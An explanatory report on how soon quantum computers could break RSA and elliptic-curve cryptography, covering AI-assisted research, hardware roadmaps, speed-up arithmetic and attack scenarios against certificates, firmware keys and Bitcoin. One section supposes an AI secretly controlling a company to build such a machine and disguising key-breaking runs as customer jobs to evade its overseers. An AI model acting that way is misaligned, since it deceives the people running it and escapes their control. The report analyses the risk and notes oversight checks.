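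Language-model agents have started to do some of the work of laboratory staff. Li and colleagues list a 2026 project in which an agent carried out the long series of measurements and adjustments, called bring-up, that makes a new chip usable, on a 112-qubit superconducting processor. Such agents work from written laboratory knowledge and a library of reusable procedures. On trapped-ion machines, agents have written the control code for calibration experiments, while separate software checked each hardware operation against safety limits that people had set.

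By 2018, researchers had already organised calibration as a graph of steps and their dependencies, so that software could decide what to measure next. Agents can also write new procedures and interpret the results. They can test their work clearly on hardware, because a badly tuned qubit has a high error rate, but every attempt takes up machine time. Li and colleagues also warn that an experiment that runs successfully may still support the wrong conclusion.

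These projects show that agents can do real laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about speed, since judging that would require comparing the agents with an experienced team on the same chip. The potential gain is still large, because nobody could tune half a million qubits by hand.

### Checking the mathematics

Agents have also written a formal proof that Shor's algorithm works on keys in real use. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, by Lei Zhang, Xin Wang and colleagues, describes the project. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small trusted program checks every step. The agents researched the sources, split the claims into parts, wrote the Lean code and repaired failed proofs. People chose the question and checked that the formal statements meant what the original papers meant. That check is essential because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid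 but not that it proves the intended claim.

The project produced two main theorems:

- An algorithm with 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates factors a 2,048-bit RSA key with a probability of at least two-thirds. It makes three attempts, each with at most a one-half chance of failing, so all three fail at most one time in eight.
- An algorithm with 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates recovers a P-256 private key, again with a probability of at least two-thirds.

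Neither theorem reduces the resources an attack needs. The resource figures come from older papers, and the P-256 circuit needs 1,400 times as many Toffoli gates as Google's. The theorems also assume perfect logical qubits, so they leave out noise, error correction and the physical machine. But they reduce the risk of an undetected mistake in the mathematics, and other researchers can build on the verified parts.

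Most AI-written quantum software gets much weaker checks. Li and colleagues found that 98.9% of test circuits in three widely used quantum programming frameworks had 20 qubits or fewer, with a median of two. Larger circuits quickly become impossible to simulate exactly. In their survey, 79% of respondents to a question on checking AI-generated code said they reviewed it by hand, and 60% said they used automated tests. As agents produce more code, experts' time to review it could become the new bottleneck.

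### Fabrication, wiring, cooling and lasers

AI has clearly eased the search for codes and circuits, made accurate decoding much faster, and begun to reduce the labour of calibration. None of these projects improved chip factory yields, refrigerators, the wiring into them, or laser power. Li and colleagues sort current uses of AI into seven categories, none of which covers this kind of hardware work. However, they surveyed software, so they could easily have missed a manufacturer that uses AI in its factory.

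Better decoders help indirectly, because they reduce the number of qubits that engineers have to make, connect and cool. A surface code decoded with Cascade needs about 40% fewer physical qubits than one decoded with basic matching. Even if Google's design for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography could shrink by that much, it would still need 300,000 qubits, nearly 3,000 times as many as Willow has.

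Oratomic's design has a similar gap between the code and the equipment. Accurate two-qubit gates on neutral atoms need intense laser light, and Cain and colleagues say laboratories have achieved them only across regions of a few hundred atoms. The laser runs continuously, but the gates use it only about 0.1% of the time, so sweeping the beam across the array during idle periods could in principle serve 1,000 times as many atoms. Someone would still have to build that system and keep it accurate across the whole array.

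## How far a superintelligent system could shorten the work

AI has so far saved the most time on design, where researchers can check an idea on an ordinary computer. The time a superintelligent system could save on the whole project depends on how long the project would take without it and how much of that time people would spend waiting for hardware.

### The schedule without superintelligence

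IBM plans to build Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits and the capacity to run 100 million gates, and Blue Jay in 2033 or later, with 2,000 logical qubits and the capacity to run a billion gates. Google's smaller circuit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs 90 million Toffoli gates and 1,200 logical qubits, six times as many qubits as Starling would have. Blue Jay would have enough qubits and probably enough gates, although a Toffoli gate takes several of the simpler gates that IBM may be counting. RSA-2048 would be harder to break, because each run of Gidney's design needs about 700 million Toffoli gates, which could exceed Blue Jay's limit if IBM is counting simpler gates.

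If IBM keeps to this roadmap, it will have a code-breaking machine in 2033 at the earliest. Its progress in 2026 was mixed. In August IBM (2026) announced that it had joined and cooled two refrigerator modules of a type meant to hold hundreds of linked chips. In November IBM (2026) reported that its Nighthawk r2 chip runs more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits, which matches the number of operations in the roadmap for that year. But the links between Nighthawk chips transfer a quantum state with 99.3% fidelity, against a target of 99.9%, so their error rate still has to fall by a factor of seven.

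Starling depends more directly on Kookaburra, a processor that combines a quantum memory with a unit for logical operations. IBM (2025) expected it in 2026, and Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra* called it very probable that IBM would present it at its November conference. IBM didn't mention it in its Nighthawk announcement on the conference's first day. The omission may not be significant, but Kookaburra is the best early test of whether the 2029 date is realistic.

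*Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) collects other developers' plans. The article also promotes a company's post-quantum software, which creates an incentive to make the threat look close, but the dates come from the developers themselves.

| Developer | Planned machine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 10,000 physical qubits, 800 logical qubits | 2027 |
| Quantinuum | Sol, tuned towards 100 logical qubits | Second half of 2027 |
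| QuEra | Libra, neutral atoms | 2028 |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, fault-tolerant | 2029 |
| Microsoft | A "scalable" machine | By 2029 |
| IBM | Starling, 200 logical qubits | 2029 |
| IBM | Blue Jay, 2,000 logical qubits | 2033 or later |

IonQ has set the most ambitious date. Its current model is the Superion 256. If 256 is the number of qubits, IonQ plans to build a machine about 40 times as large by the end of 2027.

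Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is not a target date for building a quantum computer. Ostrovsky reports that in March 2026 Google announced a neutral-atom project alongside its work on superconducting chips such as Willow, so it isn't relying on one type of hardware.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is checking some of these plans independently. In October 2026, IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and Diraq joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in the last stage of its programme (The Vanguard USA, *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*). Atom Computing said this stage brings up to $300 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Micah Stoutimore, who runs the programme, said the agency was growing more confident that a "utility-scale" machine, one whose computing is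 worth more than it costs, would exist by 2033. Such a machine might be large enough to break encryption, but the definition doesn't require it.

Surveyed experts are more cautious than the companies. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a machine able to factor an RSA-2048 key in 24 hours. The average was 28% to 49% within 10 years, depending on how one reads the answer bands, and 51% to 70% within 15. This is probably the 2025 survey that Ostrovsky cites as finding a 39% chance of a dangerous machine within a decade, since 39% is about the midpoint of the 10-year range.

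Ivezic's 2026 review of the survey gives reasons not to read much into the latest rise in the upper ten-year figure, which looks sharp because the figure was 31% in Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* and 34% a year later. The panel had shrunk from 37 people to 26, and its middle answer band runs from 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their minds could move the average noticeably. The experts also answered before the much lower qubit estimates of 2026 appeared. The question sets a strict test, which neither Gidney's five-day attack on RSA nor a machine that could break only elliptic curves would pass.

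Newer forecasts give earlier dates but are vaguer. In December 2026, Channel NewsAsia reported in *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* that some experts see a significant chance of a code-breaking machine between 2029 and 2031.

The technical gap is still very large. The US Department of Energy wants 100 logical qubits running 100,000 "hard" operations by late 2028. IBM has shown 438 such operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026), so the target is about 230 times higher. Google's attack on an elliptic curve needs at least 900 times as many operations as the department's target. Heffernan cites a benchmark, not yet peer-reviewed, that scores Quantinuum's Helios at 1,504 and factoring RSA-2048 at about 250 million. To close that gap by 2033, the best score would have to grow more than fivefold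 every year.

Growth may not be that smooth. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances by overcoming barriers to scaling rather than by steadily increasing processor size. Without superintelligence, 2033 is a reasonable baseline for an early success. That is about seven years away, and most of the surveyed experts would probably call it optimistic.

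### How long the physical steps take

Some of the remaining work is intellectual: inventing error-correcting codes, laying out chips, writing control software and interpreting data. The rest is physical. People have to make the chips, assemble refrigerators or laser systems, cool the equipment, run measurements and wait for suppliers. Calibration involves both, because software can choose the measurements but each one still has to be run on the qubits.

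Developers publish few durations for the physical steps, but IBM reported that its two joined refrigerator modules cooled to 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, in under five days and reached their operating temperature, below 0.015 kelvin, shortly afterwards. If cooling were the only delay, a laboratory with one such system could test about 70 chips a year. IBM introduced Nighthawk r2 in September 2026 and plans to link two r3 chips in 2027, so it seems to produce a new version about once a year. Cooling must therefore take up only a small part of each hardware cycle, with the rest going to design, fabrication, packaging and testing.

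Whole machines take longer. Quantinuum plans to integrate Sol in the first quarter of 2027 and deliver it in the second half, so going from integration to delivery would alone take between three months and a year. Atom Computing and Microsoft are building a neutral-atom machine called Magne for Denmark. Its funder published the plan in July 2025 and expected the machine to be ready about 18 months later, around the start of 2027. Independent testing also takes time. IonQ's agreement with DARPA covers several generations of its machines and runs through 2029.

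Some measurements are slow because the events being measured are rare, and no amount of intelligence can make those events happen sooner. Alice & Bob's smallest design, for example, needs cat qubits that go about 100 years between bit flips. The company's largest error-correction chip has 12 cat qubits, according to Heffernan. If each one met that requirement, the chip would have about one bit flip every eight years.

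To get round this, engineers could measure the flip rate with few photons, when flips are more common, and extrapolate to higher photon numbers. The extrapolation fails if another source of errors dominates at those numbers. They could also build a thousand such qubits and wait about a month for one flip, but that is about 80 times as many qubits as the company's largest chip has.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

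Suppose a project spends a share *f* of its calendar time on thought. AI makes the thought *s* times faster and cuts the time for physical work by a factor of *h*. Then

new duration = old duration × (*f*/*s* + (1 − *f*)/*h*)

Computer designers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program will run if they speed up one part of it.

In a hypothetical ten-year programme that is 60% thought, making thought 100 times faster would reduce six years of work to about three weeks. The four years of physical work would remain, so the programme would take about 4.1 years. Infinitely fast thought would save only another three weeks. If better designs also halved the number of hardware cycles, and the physical time fell in proportion, the total would drop to about 2.1 years.

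The next table varies the other assumptions for the same ten-year programme, while thought stays 100 times faster. The inputs are invented and are not estimates of any real project.

| Share of time spent on thought | Physical work unchanged | Physical work halved | Physical work cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 years | 3.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 60% | 4.1 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |
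| 90% | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |

So once thinking is much faster, speeding it up further hardly changes the outcome. The outcome then depends on *f* and *h*, and nobody has measured either for a quantum computer.

It's easy to overestimate *f*, because it includes only the time when hardware work can't proceed until someone finishes thinking. That may be much less than the share of working hours that staff spend on thought. If a theorist designs a better code while a refrigerator cools, the design work delays no one, so an AI that did it in a minute wouldn't shorten the project.

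The field's history suggests that a large share of the work is physical. Preskill's Q2B 2025 keynote, published on the blog Quantum Frontiers, dates the basic theory of fault tolerance to 1996, and 30 years later the largest logical circuits still run only hundreds of hard operations. But researchers also thought a lot about how to make better qubits during those 30 years. A superintelligent system in 1996 might have found today's designs in far fewer attempts, so we can't derive a value for *f* from the delay.

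### How fast the thinking already goes

By late 2026 AI companies were reporting large gains in the thinking part of the work. According to Heffernan, Anthropic announced on 16 October that its model Claude Mythos 5 had worked for 53 hours, with minimal human input, and designed a circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve. The circuit has one-seventeenth as many gates as the previous design with the fewest qubits, and needs only 12% more qubits. In September the organizers of the ECDSA.fail contest reported that researchers and AI agents had together cut its score for the same step by 86.1%, to about a seventh of what it was.

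These are real reductions in the work an attacker's machine would have to do. Point addition takes up most of the running time of an elliptic-curve attack, so a better circuit for it should make the whole attack faster. But the factor of 17 compares Anthropic's circuit with one that used many extra gates to save qubits, so it doesn't mean that the best known attack became 17 times faster. The factor also measures the quality of a design, not the speed of research. Estimating *s* would require timing a human team on the same task.

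Checking results can also take longer than finding them, as it did for the Oratomic team, which spent months on verification. If human checking made up a fifth of the thinking in the illustrative programme and stayed at its old speed, the total would be about 5.2 years instead of 4.1. Formal proofs and automatic tests could remove much of that delay for circuits. They help less with a claim such as "this new coating will halve the noise", which someone has to test on a chip.

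Mythos 5 produced its circuit in just over two days. That same autumn, IBM was still working towards links that meet its target and planning next year's chip. A superintelligent system would presumably widen this gap between design and construction at first, producing better designs faster than anyone could build them.

### Whether thought can replace physical work

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things also limit progress, such as slow experiments or a shortage of data. In his example, particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thinks AI will gradually find ways around the other limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse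 forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, which is also a tenfold speedup.

A tenfold speed-up would reduce the seven-year baseline to about eight months. That is less than half the time planned for Magne, a much smaller machine based on technology that its builders already had. In the illustrative programme, even if thinking were 100 times faster, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting the physical work to less than a quarter.

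**Fewer trials.** Engineers often change one feature of a chip at a time so they can tell which change helped. A system that understood the physics better could test many changes on one chip and separate their effects in the data. It might also rule out designs whose flaws people would discover only by building them. This seems the most plausible way to halve the number of hardware cycles. Better understanding would help less when a larger machine behaves in a way that no smaller one did, and Google's warning about scaling barriers suggests that this will keep happening.

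**Simulation.** Ordinary computers can already model heat flow, microwave circuits and laser beams well enough to replace many experiments. They can also simulate the parity checks of a large surface code under an assumed pattern of noise, because those checks use only Clifford gates. But someone has to measure the noise first. It often starts with defects in materials, and the behavior of large numbers of strongly interacting electrons is one of the things physicists want a quantum computer to calculate. Preskill notes that a lack of training data holds back AI models of such matter, and that this data has to come from experiments and quantum simulations. Simulation will probably save more time on refrigerators and optics than on the qubits themselves.

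**More laboratories and robots.** Ten laboratories can test ten designs at once, but they can't work on ten generations at once if each depends on the results of the last. Robots could keep a laboratory running 168 hours a week instead of about 40, which might speed up manual work as much as fourfold but wouldn't make a refrigerator cool any faster. They would also need skills that technicians have never written down, such as recognising a good wire bond or knowing which mirror to adjust when a laser drifts. An AI could learn these from cameras and instrument records if it had access to a working laboratory and time to practise.

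**Smaller machines.** A superintelligent system can cut physical work most directly by designing a smaller machine. Nighthawk r3 will have 2,034 physical qubits, of which 520 will be programmable. At that ratio, Google's machine, with half a million programmable qubits, would need about two million physical ones. A design with a tenth of the qubits would save most of the fabrication, wiring and cooling. But the smallest designs need better qubits or run for months, so longer development or a slower attack would offset part of the saving.

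Supply chains limit all four approaches. A superintelligent system could order parts sooner and plan around shortages, but a factory that makes ten refrigerators a month can't make a hundred without new equipment and staff. Money can ease these limits. IonQ raised $2 billion in October 2026 and owns a chip foundry, SkyWater, so it depends less on outside manufacturers than most of its rivals do. But intelligence alone isn't enough to buy a foundry, because the purchase also requires legal work and regulatory approval.

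Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to learn by using a technology and much of what they know is unwritten. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people with good tools on most real tasks, so they would reject the idea of superintelligence assumed here. Their point about unwritten knowledge applies well to quantum hardware. The comparison with electricity applies less well, since factories across the economy had to reorganise to benefit from it, whereas a code-breaking machine has to work in only one place.

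Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who answered Mosca and Piani's survey, described the main obstacles for each type of hardware, including lost photons, poor links between superconducting chips and the slow operation of neutral atoms. Ivezic reports that Coish concluded the limits are mainly engineering problems and that someone will probably break RSA within 15 to 20 years. A superintelligent system would face the same problems, and each requires many rounds of building and measuring.

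If thought takes up 60% of the seven-year baseline, making it 100 times faster shortens the project to 2.8 years, and halving the hardware cycles as well shortens it to 1.4. If thought takes up only 30% and the physical work stays the same, the project takes 4.9 years. Roughly one and a half to five years therefore seems reasonable for a superintelligent system that started today with a well-funded laboratory, although the inputs are guesses. A later start would save less time, because people would already have done more of the physical work. If such a system appeared in 2031 and the project was on schedule for 2033, it could save at most two years.

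The work could go much faster if suitable hardware already exists. IonQ estimates that 19,397 trapped ions could break an elliptic-curve key in 25.7 days per attempt, and it plans a machine with 10,000 qubits in 2027. If IonQ builds that machine and an AI halves the number of ions needed, the machine would already be large enough and only new software would remain, which might take days. But IonQ expects only 800 logical qubits from those 10,000, while Google's circuit needs 1,200. The ions would also have to meet the error rates assumed in IonQ's estimate. The chance of such a shortcut will grow as companies build larger machines for other purposes.

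### Whether an AI could build the machine in secret

An AI system running in a data centre can't build anything without people or robots to do the physical work. It would need money, a building, specialised equipment and technicians for more than a year. It could hire people through a company it secretly controlled, but the staff and suppliers would know they were building a quantum computer, even if they didn't know who had ordered it or why.

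Some types of quantum computer would be easier to hide than others. IBM's two refrigerator modules together are more than eight feet tall and eight feet wide, and IBM plans for each module to hold thousands of qubits by the time Starling is ready. At 5,000 qubits per module, Google's design would need 100 modules, which would form a row about 120 metres long. The industry is small, so an order of that size would be hard to conceal. A machine with 12,000 neutral atoms might fit in an ordinary laboratory, which would make it much easier to hide, but it would take about nine months to break each key.

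An AI might not need to hide the machine. The same computer that breaks encryption can simulate molecules and materials, and companies are openly raising billions of dollars to build one. An AI that already helped run such a company could speed up the official project and conceal only how it planned to use the computer. An attack on one elliptic-curve key would take about 20 minutes on a fast machine and might pass for a customer's calculation. The same attack would occupy all of a slow machine for weeks or months, and the owners would probably want to know why. They could make misuse harder by checking each circuit before running it and keeping that check outside the AI's control.

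A government is better placed to build the machine in secret, because it can pay for laboratories, restrict what staff publish and buy through existing defence suppliers. Mosca and Piani asked experts about hidden work by states, companies and criminals. Ivezic reports that most of the 22 who answered thought it could shift the machine's arrival date by two years or more, and 27% put the effect at over three years. These are opinions about work the experts can't observe, and none of the respondents was based in China, which they consider the most likely challenger to North America. In November 2026 China publicly showed Qianzhen, a neutral-atom prototype designed to connect several processors.

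Published research is also becoming a less reliable guide to how far ahead a secret project might be. Google withheld its attack circuits, and Oratomic's researchers considered which methods were responsible to publish and briefed US officials before releasing their paper. Physics World reports that Aaronson doubts withholding a circuit helps for long, since other groups may soon find it once they know it exists. A state with a superintelligent system wouldn't need that knowledge, and could develop better circuits privately while its laboratories built the hardware. Outsiders might see only the purchases, the recruitment and a fall in the number of papers.

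## Which cryptography the machine would break, and how fast

A code-breaking quantum computer would recover private keys for RSA, elliptic curves and Diffie-Hellman, the original key-agreement method, which uses powers and remainders. It wouldn't break AES. But if an attacker had recorded a conversation in which two strangers used one of those methods to agree on an AES key, the attacker could recover that key with the quantum computer and then decrypt the rest of the conversation with an ordinary one.

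"Break encryption" therefore fairly describes what would happen to a connection that relied on the old key agreement. The phrase would be wrong for two offices that had exchanged an AES key by courier, because they would have used no public-key cryptography for Shor's algorithm to attack. The table uses resource estimates collected by Żarski and colleagues and running times from Google, Gidney and Oratomic.

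| Algorithm | Main use | Best known quantum attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Signatures, older key exchange | Shor's algorithm, about 1,400 logical qubits | Private key in about 5 days on a fast machine |
| Diffie-Hellman | Key agreement | Shor's algorithm | Shared key recovered |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Key agreement, signatures | Shor's algorithm, 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits | Private key in 18 to 23 minutes on a fast machine, 264 days on a small atomic one |
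| AES-128 | Encrypting data | Grover's algorithm, about 2⁶⁴ steps in a row | No practical attack |
| AES-256 | Encrypting data | Grover's algorithm, about 2¹²⁸ steps in a row | No practical attack |
| SHA-256 | Short digests of files and messages | Grover's algorithm, about 2¹²⁸ steps to match a given digest | No practical attack |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Post-quantum key agreement and signatures | Lattice reduction, at exponential cost | No known practical attack |
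| SLH-DSA | Post-quantum signatures | General search on a hash function such as SHA-256 | No known practical attack |

Żarski and colleagues stress that the figures for the post-quantum methods describe only the best attacks known so far, and researchers have already broken two former candidates, SIKE and Rainbow, with ordinary computers. The theoretical attack on lattices that Anthropic announced in November 2026 doesn't change the table, because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to an IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

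### Grover's algorithm and AES

Grover's algorithm searches for the one input that gives the right answer. To attack AES, an attacker takes a piece of text whose encrypted form is known and looks for the key that encrypts the text to that form. The machine starts with an equal superposition of all possible keys and repeats two operations. First it runs AES on the whole superposition and flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. Then it reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude below the average moves to the same distance above it.

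With four possible keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The flip changes the right key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The reflection then takes that key's amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a measurement gives the right key after one round. With more keys, each round adds only a little to the right key's amplitude, and a search through N keys takes about π/4 × √N rounds.

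AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ keys, so the search takes on the order of 2⁶⁴ rounds, one after another. If each round took a microsecond, the attack would last about 460,000 years. A round would take longer than that, because it has to compute AES. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda uses a highly optimised circuit that needs 232 T gates in sequence for each round. At a microsecond per gate, the attack would take about 107 million years.

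People often conclude from the square root that a quantum computer effectively halves a key's length, making AES-128 as weak as a 64-bit key is today. A 64-bit key is weak because ordinary computers can split the work of guessing it. In Valsorda's example, one processor needs nearly 3,000 years to try every 64-bit key, while 65,536 processors need 16 days.

Quantum computers share a Grover search much less efficiently. If *k* machines each search an equal part of the N keys, each needs about √(N/*k*) rounds, so the attack gets only √*k* times faster. With 65,536 machines, it would be 256 times faster but would still take about 1,800 years at a microsecond per round. A million machines would need about 460 years. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the search.

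Valsorda uses the 232-gate circuit to calculate that breaking one AES-128 key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers, each with 724 logical qubits. He estimates that this would require 4.3 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking an elliptic-curve key. This overstates the gap, because he multiplies gates by qubits for AES but counts only gates for the curve. Multiplying gates by qubits in both cases gives a factor of roughly 3 × 10²⁰, which is still far too large for the attack on AES to be practical.

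A superintelligent system would also have little room to improve the attack. The size of the AES circuit contributes a factor of only about 2¹⁷ to the total work of 2¹⁰⁴·⁵. Even if the circuit were a single gate on a single qubit, which is impossible, the total would still be about 2⁸⁷. To do much better, the AI would have to find a weakness in AES itself.

Standards bodies largely agree. NIST's draft transition plan disallows RSA and elliptic curves from 2035 but keeps every AES key size, and Germany's information security office still recommends AES-128 for new systems. The US rules for national security systems, however, require AES-256. Valsorda interprets this as a preference for using one oversized standard everywhere. Żarski and colleagues note that several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. Using the longer key is a reasonable precaution but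 much less urgent than replacing RSA.

Hash functions such as SHA-256 are similarly resistant, even in Bitcoin mining, which seems ideal for Grover's algorithm because miners compete by computing SHA-256 as many times as they can. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer able to compute SHA-256 in one microsecond, far faster than is realistic, would match only 0.25 trillion ordinary attempts per second, while a popular mining machine makes about 110 trillion.

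### How many keys a year

A machine that takes 18 minutes to break an elliptic-curve key could break about 29,000 keys a year if it ran continuously. One that takes a week per key could break 52. The 11,961-atom machine, at 264 days per key, would take a little over two years to break three.

Attackers could improve on these rates by breaking several keys together. Some of the computation is the same for every key on a curve, and some of the arithmetic takes fewer gates per key when done in batches. Such savings cut the number of Toffoli gates per key from about 200 million to 50 million in the photonic design that held the previous record for the fewest gates. Batching the arithmetic takes many more logical qubits, however. If Google's circuit improved by the same factor, one machine could break about 117,000 keys a year.

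That is still a small fraction of the keys in use, because a browser and a website usually agree on a new key for each session. A server that opened 1,000 connections a second would create 86.4 million session keys a day. At 29,000 keys a year, one machine would need about 3,000 years to decrypt that day's traffic. Even one person who opened 100 connections a day would create keys faster than the machine could break them.

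Some older recordings would take much less work to decrypt. Before TLS 1.3, browsers often sent the session key encrypted with the server's fixed RSA key. Factoring that RSA key's modulus would expose every recorded session that used it, so five days of work could reveal years of traffic.

An attacker with so few attempts would choose long-lived keys that many systems trust. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* lists root certificates, code-signing certificates and the keys that programs use to log in to one another, because each gives an attacker access until someone discovers the break or revokes the key.

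A few cryptocurrency systems would be even better targets than a long-lived key. The privacy service Tornado Cash and part of Ethereum's design depend on fixed public numbers, chosen once during setup. Babbush and colleagues point out that a single quantum computation on those numbers would give the attacker a permanent backdoor, usable afterwards from an ordinary computer. A machine that took nine months to do this would therefore be almost as useful to the attacker as one that took 18 minutes.

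### Decryption and forgery

Switching to post-quantum encryption protects later messages, but not those an attacker has already recorded. An attacker can therefore store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

A forged signature, by contrast, only works on someone who still trusts the key. If a bank retires an RSA key in 2030 and every browser stops accepting it, an attacker who recovers the private key in 2033 can't use it to impersonate the bank. But the attacker could still backdate a contract and sign it with the recovered key. The key's owner would then need independent evidence, such as a copy lodged with a notary, to show that the signature was false.

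Encryption therefore has to change before anyone sends a secret, while signatures can wait until shortly before the machine exists. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) used this difference to argue that encryption was more urgent, while warning that signatures would be hard to replace. That argument weakens as the expected date of the machine gets closer. A forger can install software, log in as an administrator or move money, which can do more damage than reading old mail.

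### A recorded diplomatic message

Suppose an embassy sent a confidential cable in 2024 over a link that used elliptic-curve key agreement, and a foreign intelligence service recorded the connection. The recording includes the public numbers the two sides exchanged. One run of Shor's algorithm on either side's number gives the session key, and the cable then takes moments to decrypt.

The run would take about 20 minutes on Google's machine and 264 days on the small atomic one. Either wait might be acceptable if the cable named an informant or described a negotiating position that still mattered. The harder problem is choosing what to decrypt. If the service had recorded 10,000 sessions, the fast machine would need about four months to open them all, while the atomic machine would need more than 7,000 years. Its operators would have to pick a few sessions using clues that encryption usually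 doesn't hide, such as each session's time, length and two addresses.

Only protection the embassy already had in place in 2024 could keep the cable secret once the machine arrives. A key delivered by courier would have been enough. So would post-quantum key agreement, provided nobody later broke the method. Many systems combine a post-quantum method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker has to defeat both.

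### A live bank connection

An attacker who records a customer's banking session and breaks its key 18 minutes later can read the account details, and perhaps a password. If the customer has logged out by then, the attacker can no longer alter a payment.

To interfere with payments as they happen, the attacker would compute the private key for the bank's certificate, the signed document a browser uses to check which public key belongs to the bank. The bank sends its certificate to every visitor, so the attacker can start computing the key days before the attack. With the private key and a position on the network between customer and bank, the attacker can pose as the bank, open a second connection to the real bank, and read or change whatever the customer and bank send each other.

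Post-quantum encryption alone doesn't prevent this. The customer's browser would agree on a perfectly secure key, but it would be agreeing with the attacker.

A slow machine would have more trouble. If the bank's certificate lasted 90 days and the bank chose a new key at each renewal, an attack that took 264 days would finish too late. Some organisations keep the same key when they renew a certificate, which removes that protection. Separate checks, such as confirming a large transfer by phone, would also limit the theft.

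The lasting remedy is a post-quantum signature, but browsers also have to stop accepting the old kind. Otherwise, an attacker can present a forged old-style certificate and avoid the new signature. According to Techzine, Cloudflare stresses that organisations must disable the old methods completely to prevent such "downgrade" attacks.

### A certificate authority's key

Browsers trust the bank's certificate because a company called a certificate authority has signed it. Each browser carries a list of authorities it trusts. An attacker who recovers one authority's private key can issue certificates for almost any website, including the websites of banks that have never dealt with that authority.

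The fast machine would need about 20 minutes if the key were on a 256-bit curve. Certificate authorities often use longer keys for their root certificates, which are the most important, but this helps only a little. Breaking a 3,072-bit RSA key takes about three times as many Toffoli gates as breaking a 2,048-bit key, so it would take roughly two weeks at the speed of Gidney's design. Root certificates often remain valid for more than a decade, so even a machine that took nine months would finish long before they expired.

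The main existing safeguard has the same weakness. Major browsers expect a website's certificate to carry signed receipts from public logs, which let owners notice false certificates for their sites. But the logs also sign those receipts with RSA or P-256 keys. An attacker could spend about another hour on the fast machine breaking two or three log keys, then forge receipts for certificates that never appeared in any log.

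Once someone noticed the forged certificates, browser makers could remove the authority from their trusted lists, and the forgeries would stop working on every updated device. Every website that relied on that authority would need a new certificate from a different one. The attacker could start forging another authority's certificates, so the lasting remedy is for browsers to accept only post-quantum signatures.

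### A software-update signing key

Phones, cars and industrial controllers install an update only if its signature matches a public key that the manufacturer built into them. An attacker with the matching private key can sign malicious software that these devices accept as genuine. Breaking one key for a widely sold product could give the attacker control of millions of devices.

The attacker still has to deliver the update by breaking into the manufacturer's servers, intercepting downloads or getting physical access to the device. Computing the private key takes about 20 minutes for a 256-bit curve or five days for RSA-2048. Since some firmware keys stay trusted for more than ten years, even the machine that takes 264 days would be fast enough.

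Replacing the key is easy when the device can accept a new one through an ordinary update, signed with the old key while the old key is still safe. But some devices have the key, or the program that checks it, permanently built into the hardware. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that such protections may be impossible to update after purchase (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). It said that buyers who neglect this now could face costly hardware replacement (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026).

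For new devices, manufacturers can use signatures that depend only on hash functions. NIST has standardised several, including SLH-DSA. The recent lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Hash-based signatures are therefore a good choice for a device that must check signatures for 20 years and can't be changed.

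### A Bitcoin wallet whose public key is exposed

Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend its coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. Many wallets publicly reveal only a hash of their public key, and Shor's algorithm can't use a hash. Other wallets' public keys are exposed, either because an old type of address records the key openly or because the owner has already spent from the same address. Babbush and colleagues estimate that about 6.9 million bitcoins are exposed in one of these ways.

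About 1.7 million bitcoins are in the oldest type of address, many in lots of 50, the early reward for mining. If all were in lots of 50, there would be 34,000 keys to break, which would take one fast machine about 14 months. The atomic machine could break only one key every nine months, so its owner would start with the one holding the most bitcoins.

An owner can stop this kind of attack by moving the coins to a new address that shows only a hash, and never reusing it. But every payment reveals the public key while it waits for miners to add it to the blockchain, which takes about ten minutes on average. A fast machine can do the first half of its computation in advance, since that half is the same for every wallet, and then finish about nine minutes after the key appears. The chance of a wait longer than nine minutes is *e*^(−0.9), or just under 41%, so a thief could get a competing payment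 in first roughly that often, assuming the network is uncongested and miners prefer the higher fee.

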